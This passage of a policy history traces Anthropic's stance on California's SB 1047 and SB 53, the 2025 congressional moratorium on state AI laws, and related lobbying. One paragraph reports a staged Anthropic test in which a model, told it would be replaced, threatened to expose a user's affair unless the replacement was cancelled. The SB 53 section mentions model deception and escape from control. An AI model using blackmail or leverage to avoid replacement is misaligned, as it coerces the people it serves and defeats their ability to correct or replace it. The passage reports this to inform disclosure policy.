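| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for coverage | The division's mandate was broad and vague | Partly. The division is gone, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remains, and the agency also writes binding rules for audits |
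| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | They have nothing to do with catastrophes | Yes |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Federal rules already require them | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the plan | Broad wording could encourage leaks of trade secrets | No. Protection covers any breach of the developer's safety duties and any model that poses an unreasonable risk |
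| Expect less precise and reproducible test procedures | Methods are changing, and developers cannot specify every test months ahead | Partly. Developers must record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but only where reasonably possible |
| Make sure that outsiders can test a model before its release | One reading of the text would prevent it | Yes. The duties that apply before release exempt reasonable evaluation |
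| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | The bill does not need them | Yes. A senior officer signs an ordinary statement of compliance |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete the catch-all clause | Defence is a federal matter, and the clause is vague | Mostly no. The clause remains, and the duties give way only where they strictly conflict with a federal contract |
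| Publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the division | The division would no longer exist | Mostly. The attorney general receives the redacted plan and can demand the full one |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | The rules could reach thousands of businesses, even food vendors | No |
| Treat a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training) as new only if this cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A clear threshold would spare smaller companies | Partly. The bill uses $10 million and a compute threshold, without the 10% test |
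| Replace deletion of a model with a few copies under high security | Deletion could destroy an enormously expensive asset | Partly. The bill no longer mentions deletion, but courts can order any relief they think appropriate |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | A short deadline distracts the people dealing with the incident | No |

The most important change was to enforcement. If a developer had spent $200 million on computing for a model and skipped a required test, but nothing had gone wrong, the June version would have let the state seek a fine of up to $20 million. In that case, the final bill allowed a fine only if the omission created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Because the final bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable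 risk of critical harm, an injunction could in principle have kept a model off the market. Anthropic had wanted to reserve such *model blocking*, the legal power to stop the release or use of a dangerous model, for imminent, catastrophic risks.

Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that American courts already use in negligence cases. This shifted the test from how confident a developer could be in the outcome to whether it had taken sensible precautions.

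The final bill moved the start of compulsory outside audits from 2028 to 2026 and added new rules for auditors. Anthropic had not objected to outside audits in July, but the new rules became one of its main concerns in August.

### Amodei's letter to Newsom

The Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill on 15 August, and six days later Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom. In this letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text about halfway between its own version and the original bill. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this".

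Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He offered to help inform the governor's decision, described what Anthropic would want from the state if the bill became law, and added general principles for regulation that applied whether or not it passed into law. This was consistent with the July letter, since legislators had made only some of the changes requested in it. But Amodei also said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which newspapers and legislators could easily read as support, and Anthropic could later say that it had never formally endorsed the bill.

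Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. First, it would require every covered developer to have a safety plan and be honest about it. Some companies still had no plan, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. Second, liability would encourage developers to write plans that worked. Third, companies would have to put more effort into the science of preventing catastrophes. He expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years, so these benefits could matter soon.

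Amodei's main doubt was how the bill's audit rules would fit together. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance on safety plans, but it would also write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the general duty of reasonable care. If auditors treated the guidance as the definition of reasonable care, developers would in practice have to follow it. Amodei did not expect this outcome, but he thought the text was ambiguous enough to allow it.

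He also worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, though he considered this power much narrower than the earlier ones. He repeated Anthropic's objections to the checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. He called these burdens manageable, provided that California's executive branch showed restraint.

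Amodei attributed the disagreement over the bill to the speed of AI progress, which he said makes regulation urgent but also leaves the right precautions unsettled. In an essay two years later, he related this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2024 he favored adaptable regulation, which requires a safety process without dictating its contents. He thought more detailed rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in as little as two to three years.

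This was a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when he called in the Senate for compulsory testing. SB 1047 did not require models to pass a government test, yet Anthropic found its enforcement too rigid. One difference was that he had wanted NIST to oversee the tests, whereas Anthropic doubted a new state agency would have the necessary expertise.

Clark was Anthropic's head of policy throughout, but he signed neither letter. His ideas do appear in Amodei's letter, which mentions private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes as one way to encourage companies to write effective plans. Amodei links there to Clark and Hadfield's 2023 paper on regulatory markets.

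### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

Some of the bill's strongest supporters thought it was already modest. On 7 August, a week before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it had no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model. Two of the four, Bengio and Russell, had testified beside Amodei a year earlier and wanted a dedicated federal agency. By their standard, a bill with weaker enforcement and no Frontier Model Division would have fallen below the minimum.

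Anthropic's passage on deterrence especially worried safety advocates because in it the company called catastrophes hypothetical and asked the state to focus on companies that had already caused one. Liability can discourage carelessness, but compensation is of little use to people who have died. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so possible damages beyond that amount add nothing to the deterrent. And a court has to decide whether a defect in the plan contributed to the disaster, which may take years.

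Anthropic accepted enforcement before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish a safety plan, didn't implement its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It also argued that a rule based on poor evidence could commit the whole industry to bad practices. That is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to oppose a regulator that can change its guidance as the evidence improves. Anthropic thought such a regulator would be unpredictable and might follow a political agenda.

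The critics were right that the amendments weakened enforcement, and Anthropic had asked for several of the changes in its letter. But the bill still required developers to submit to annual outside audits, gave employees broad protection, and allowed the attorney general to go to court before any harm occurred. Senator Wiener accepted the amendments. He said they had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. In a statement his office issued after the Assembly vote, he called the bill a "light touch" measure that codified commitments the largest companies had already made.

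### Opposition from companies and members of Congress

Most of the industry opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken American leadership in technology and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. Meta releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small businesses rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. He also said the bill was based on standards that did not exist.

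Amodei's August letter responded to the claim about small companies by noting that the bill covered large developers such as Anthropic and largely exempted smaller ones. He said the amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's earlier concerns about innovation. In June, the Assembly committee had addressed one fear about open-source models by saying that developers would need a shutdown capability only for models they controlled. Meta's concern remained, since developers still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with a model after modifying it. Anthropic shared some of Sherman's worry about missing standards, and its solution was to let companies write their own plans until better standards existed.

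OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint. Amodei agreed that national security risks might, in theory, be a federal matter, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, and no federal bill was close to passing.

In July Anthropic had predicted that its amendments could broaden support for the bill, but they did not win over the main opponents. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amended text was clearer and more flexible but still saw substantial problems in its basic design. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the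 amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to the way it decided which models to regulate (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

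Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

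These reasons support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a safety law should cover more developers, which would have increased the burden on the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting. If the danger depends on how a model is used, a law should regulate the hospitals, banks and other organisations that deploy AI, and may leave the developer of a general model with few duties. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that rules about use would be impossible to enforce once a company had built a dangerous system. His argument is strongest for models that people can download, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can block some harmful uses.

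Anthropic's amendments barely addressed Newsom's objections. The company had focused on the state's enforcement powers and the new agency, and the governor criticised neither in his veto message. He may have had unstated reasons, since companies and members of his own party in Congress were pressuring him. But nothing in his stated reasons suggests that he would have signed a bill closer to Anthropic's version.

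According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he blamed paralysis in Congress for the lack of federal rules. Newsom then convened the working group that Cuéllar co-led, and its study informed the successor bill, SB 53.

### The case for targeted regulation, October 2024

A month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called on governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to hasty laws that held back progress without preventing harm. The company said it had been positive about SB 1047 overall, which was more favorable than Amodei's carefully worded August letter. But it called the bill imperfect and said it had failed to win enough support.

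Anthropic argued for acting soon because models were improving quickly. In October 2023, its Claude 2 model could solve 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks. A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49%. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the 81.2% that human experts achieved. Neither test measures the ability to carry out an attack. On weapons, Anthropic said that frontier models still gave relatively little help beyond what existing software and the internet offered, though the amount was growing rapidly. Its case for acting soon depended on that trend continuing.

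In the post, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for regulation. It argued that companies should publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, with some way to check their accuracy, and that the law should give companies an incentive to make their plans effective. It also argued for simple rules that avoid unnecessary burdens, partly because badly designed rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes.

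Anthropic was now more flexible about the incentive and open to ideas it had resisted in its July letter. In that letter, it had made liability after a catastrophe the centre of its proposal and said that the state should not prescribe what a plan contained. The October post does not mention liability. Its suggested options include letting regulators list the threats a plan must address, specify standards for it, or hold a company to account if its plan was obviously worse than its competitors'. Each of these would let officials judge a plan before any harm occurred. Anthropic said it was uncertain which method was best and did not commit to any of them.

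The company also disagreed with one of Newsom's main reasons for the veto. It argued that regulating AI by use made little sense for general products such as Claude and ChatGPT, because the same product can write computer code or, in principle, help someone cause a catastrophe. It preferred to regulate the underlying model, which is easier to track because building one takes so much money and so many specialised chips. For businesses that build their own products on a model, it thought rules for particular uses might make more sense. It said the law should neither favour nor penalise open models, except where tests showed that they posed a greater or smaller risk.

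Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would apply the same rules across the country, draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. Because Congress might be too slow, the company wanted to pursue federal and state laws at the same time, with state regulation as a "backstop". When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic again said that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but would not wait for Washington to agree (Anthropic, 2025).

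The October post also said that federal regulation could preempt state laws. It did not say how strong the federal rules would have to be for Anthropic to accept preemption. That question became pressing in 2025, when Congress considered suspending state AI laws.

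## The proposed ban on state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Anthropic had said the previous October that federal regulation could preempt state laws, but this proposal contained no federal regulation of AI companies. Anthropic opposed the ban. The large technology companies had pushed for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

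### What the House passed

The proposed ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It was on page 277 of a 1,038-page bill, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. The full wording is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

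The House wrote two exceptions into the ban. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to use, provided those laws put no special requirements on AI. A requirement under a general law was acceptable if it treated AI and comparable software alike. But the drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading the second exception covered an ordinary consumer protection law only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to use, which is rarely the case.

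The definition of an automated decision system was even broader, covering any process derived from statistics or data analysis that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A simple formula for ranking job applicants would qualify, though it has almost nothing in common with a frontier model.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban and had a memo prepared on the laws it would affect. She noted that states could still have passed AI laws but had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. The table gives some examples from the memo, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

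| State or local law | What it does | Effect of the ban, on Cantwell's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI act, due to start in February 2026 | Requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems | Not enforceable |
| California's training data law | Makes developers publish information about the data behind generative AI | Not enforceable |
| Rent-setting bans in Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis | Stop landlords from using AI systems to set rents | Not enforceable |
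| Privacy laws in 17 states | Let people opt out of automated profiling | Provisions on AI not enforceable, the rest unaffected |
| Montana's law on election deepfakes | Lets candidates sue over undisclosed AI fakes shortly before a vote | Not enforceable, because the remedies are civil |
| New Hampshire's rules for its own agencies | Forbid uses such as live biometric surveillance without a warrant | Not enforceable for AI the state buys commercially |
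| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Protects performers against imitations of their voices | Possibly not enforceable |

None of these laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills. The ban would have stopped either state from enforcing its bill's central requirement, that developers publish a safety plan, because the ban covered documentation requirements that applied only to AI. It therefore threatened the future safety laws that mattered most to Anthropic, as well as existing laws on discrimination, privacy and deepfakes.

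The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of support for the ban, since members were also voting on taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

### Amodei's article and the lobbying behind it

On 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was privately lobbying members of Congress to vote against the ban, citing two people familiar with the matter. The lobbying irritated White House officials, who saw preemption as central to their AI policy. Anthropic declined to comment, but six days later its chief executive publicly opposed the ban in the New York Times.

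Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an article of 5 June, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He understood the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws that might burden companies or weaken the United States against China. His first objection was to the length of the ban. He believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off".

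Amodei also objected that, without a plan for a federal response, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". This is the more important objection because it applies to a ban of any length. Even a two-year moratorium with no federal rules would have left the public unprotected during the period when he expected the most dangerous changes.

In place of the moratorium, Amodei asked the White House and Congress to write a national transparency standard. Developers would have to:

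- adopt a policy for testing their models and publish it;
- describe the steps they planned to take to reduce the risks;
- disclose what they had done, after seeing the test results, to make sure a model was safe.

Until then, he wanted states to pass laws that were "narrowly focused on transparency", which the national standard could later supersede.

He was asking for less than he had in 2023, when he told the Senate that models should have to pass tests before release. He now presented disclosure as a first step that would help Congress decide whether to do more. Critics who wanted mandatory testing could reply that, by his own estimate, Congress had only two years left to learn from the disclosures and act.

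Amodei's main example came from Anthropic's own tests. The company gave a model access to a user's emails and told it that a newer model would soon replace it. The model found evidence that the user was having an affair and threatened to tell his wife unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic staged the scenario, so the result does not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. The example supports mandatory disclosure, since the public knew about the behaviour only because Anthropic chose to publish it. It is weaker support for state legislation, because a federal rule could require the same disclosure.

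On 25 June, Clark testified to a House committee about competition with China. He said the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" without safety (Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Before the hearing, he told Semafor that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do (Semafor, *Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025). In September, in written answers to members' questions, he asked Congress to give permanent legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, so that the government could keep testing frontier models for national security risks (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*). Anthropic thought this federal policy and the transparency standard should come before any limit on the states.

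### The case for the ban and Anthropic's answers

Supporters of the ban first pointed to the number of different state rules that companies might face. According to Albergotti, states considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted around 100. A company that sells one model over the internet cannot easily make a different version for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and argued that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to regulate interstate commerce.

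Anthropic largely accepted this. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (October 2025) wrote that the company had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork. It disagreed about what should happen before Congress acted. If states confined themselves to similar transparency rules, as he had suggested in June, a developer could meet most of them with the same documents. This answer works less well for the roughly 100 laws that states had passed in 2024, which covered many other subjects, and Anthropic had no way to stop states from passing more.

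Supporters also argued that differing state rules would hurt small companies most. Working out what each law requires costs a firm with ten employees about as much as one with ten thousand. The American Innovators Network, a group representing start-ups, said that complying with a patchwork of state laws "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

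Amodei replied in October that a law can exempt small companies. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, applied its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and he said the company had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also denied that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, noting that tens of thousands of them were its customers. A revenue threshold is a good answer for laws on frontier models, but it does little for a small business that uses AI to screen tenants or job applicants. A law like Colorado's may cover such a business because of what the system decides. The House ban also made no allowance for size, so it would have freed the richest developers from state AI laws along with the start-ups.

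The third argument was about competition with China. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, called the moratorium "essential to preserving America's global leadership in AI", and Cruz's committee said it would help the United States beat China by encouraging investment. If state laws slow American developers and Chinese developers face no similar delay, the American lead shrinks. This was probably the supporters' most persuasive argument to Republican senators, many of whom would otherwise have sided with the states.

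Amodei answered that American chips in Chinese data centres posed a much greater risk to that lead than "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies". Anthropic had reason to emphasise chips, since it had long campaigned for export controls. But a government could restrict chips and also preempt state laws, so Amodei showed at most that state laws were the smaller problem. The ban's supporters did not estimate how much delay such laws would cause.

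Some supporters wanted regulation and saw the pause as a way to get better rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, told a House hearing that a national framework was better than a patchwork of state laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*. Their argument depends on Congress using the pause to write those rules. Once free of state regulation, companies would have had less reason to support a federal law, and members of Congress less reason to hurry. Amodei would have set the national standard first and ended state laws afterwards.

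### The Senate ties the ban to broadband

The House version ran into a procedural problem in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes to end debate, but Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a budget bill. The Byrd Rule lets senators remove any provision of such a bill that is mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test.

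Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first draft, published on the day of Amodei's article, required states to observe a ten-year "temporary pause" to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which funds internet connections in places that lack them. A later version added $500 million in new funds. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd Rule.

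Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and bound only states that took a share of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell thought the wording applied to all $42.45 billion of the programme, because the government could withdraw money it had already promised a state and attach the new conditions when it promised the money again (Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*). A rural state could turn down a share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but probably not all its broadband funding.

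In Cruz's own state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have put Texas's share of the money in jeopardy, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The newspaper listed Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the ban's strongest Republican opponents.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

On 29 June Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and its laws on children's safety, reached a deal with Cruz to cut the pause from ten years to five. The deal also listed laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses as examples of general laws that states could keep enforcing, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

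That condition undid much of the concession, according to *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. The ELVIS Act protects singers' voices against imitation, and the systems that imitate voices are mostly AI, so almost all of its burden falls on AI companies. A company could therefore sue to stop Tennessee from enforcing it, and the courts would have to decide what "disproportionate" meant. Blackburn's deal would have shortened the ban from ten years to five, but the ban would probably still have threatened the law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that civil rights law, product recalls and many other consumer protections would have remained.

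The compromise would not have met Amodei's objections either. It still included no federal standard, and its five-year ban was more than twice as long as he expected AI to take to change the world.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", MeriTalk reported. Her argument is nearly the same as Amodei's about the missing federal backstop, but applied to children and performers instead of frontier models. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and others to strike the moratorium from the bill. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

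The 99-1 vote exaggerates the agreement among senators, because many Republicans had been willing to accept the ban until the deal fell apart. Opposition outside the Senate was broad, however, and included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and state legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Among the legislators, 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a single letter against the ban. Conservative and liberal think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, also opposed it (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

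Anthropic's contribution was probably small beside this. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Blackburn settled the matter when she changed her mind out of concern for Tennessee's artists and children. Anthropic could offer the ban's opponents a frontier developer's testimony that it could live with state laws, which weakened the claim that such laws would cripple the industry.

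### The defence bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, also argued against state AI laws, as PYMNTS noted. In mid-September Amodei and Clark went to Washington to ask lawmakers and officials for national transparency rules and export controls (Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025)). That week Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that Congress had to act promptly on a national framework and warned against leaving AI policy to state governments. He and Anthropic both wanted a national policy, but he wanted it mainly to limit state regulation, while Anthropic wanted it to impose duties on developers.

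In November House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so a provision inside it is hard to defeat. Trump publicly backed a single federal standard, but members of both parties again defended the states' authority, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December without a vote.

Amodei had set out the company's position a few weeks earlier, in his October statement. He wrote that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed" with a single provision, the moratorium, because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". He offered to work with both parties on a national standard. By that reasoning, preemption in the defence bill was acceptable only if the bill also contained federal rules for developers. Amodei wrote parts of the statement in the first person, but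 Anthropic published it on its own website as an account of the company's positions, so it is safer evidence of Anthropic's views than his newspaper article.

On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. According to Roll Call (2026), the order also tied states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money, to their AI laws. This condition on funding revived Cruz's method, which the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and David Sacks were to recommend a national standard that would preempt state laws.

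An executive order cannot preempt state laws by itself. Preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule made under one, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. But a state legislature considering a new AI law now had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit and the loss of funds.

By Anthropic's criteria, the order had the same main defect as the moratorium, because it pressured states before any federal rules existed. Unlike the House ban, it did call for a national standard. Kratsios avoided giving details of that standard when he appeared before a House subcommittee in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports a federal framework for AI but opposes preempting state laws without stronger federal safeguards.

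Anthropic's October 2024 post and Amodei's June article both made clear that the company did not oppose preemption by a strong federal law. Its disagreement with the ban's supporters was therefore partly about timing and partly about substance. A critic who favours stricter regulation could argue that Anthropic asked for too little in return for accepting preemption, since a federal transparency rule would require disclosure without letting any official stop a dangerous release, while also preventing states from going further on the same subject. Amodei's article did not say how strict the national standard would have to be, or what should happen to state laws on other subjects, such as discrimination or deepfakes. Anthropic had to be more specific once the federal bills of 2026 included preemption clauses.

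## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025

While Congress debated the moratorium in June 2025, Dario Amodei asked states to limit their AI laws to transparency. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that month, and in July Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, his successor to the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Anthropic endorsed the California bill and criticised the New York one. Six months after the RAISE Act passed, New York agreed to rewrite it using mostly the wording of California's law.

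### The California report on frontier AI

After his veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar to lead a group of experts on frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Much of the group's reasoning appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

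The experts began by noting that AI companies know more about their models than anyone else does. They pointed to the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. To prevent something similar in AI, they wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. They also recommended outside evaluations and an incident reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

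The report identified a gap in whistleblower protection. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. An employee who reports the breach could have no protection.

The experts disagreed with Anthropic's preferred approach on one point. They cautioned against using a developer's size to decide whether a law applies, because a small company can build an influential and risky model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

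The final report also said that evidence of two dangers had grown since March, as Senator Wiener's office stressed: that models might help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people might lose control of a model. Wiener amended SB 53 in July to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

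### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any *frontier developer*, meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law deals with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

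- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million, half of SB 53's. SB 53 also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

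A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company can weaken its framework if it explains the change publicly, but it must follow the version in force.

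Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report gives basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Companies can include all this in the system cards that many already publish with their models.

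Release reports don't cover models that a company keeps for itself, so large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts before anyone is hurt if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so the blackmail experiment that Amodei used in June to argue for disclosure would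 not have been reportable, though a company might still have to mention such a result in its summary of risk assessments.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Employees in other roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

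Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making false statements about risk or breaking their own frameworks. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit is more likely to deter violations than the fine itself. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but do not face this penalty.

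### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

On 7 July, Anthropic published its own outline of a transparency law, which it said could work at the federal, state or international level. The law would require large developers to publish a "secure development framework" explaining how they assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including those from weapons of mass destruction and from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Developers would also have to publish a system card for each model, and lying about compliance would be illegal.

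SB 53 has the same main parts as Anthropic's outline, but it also requires incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks, which were not among the outline's minimum requirements. Those additions came from concerns in the expert report.

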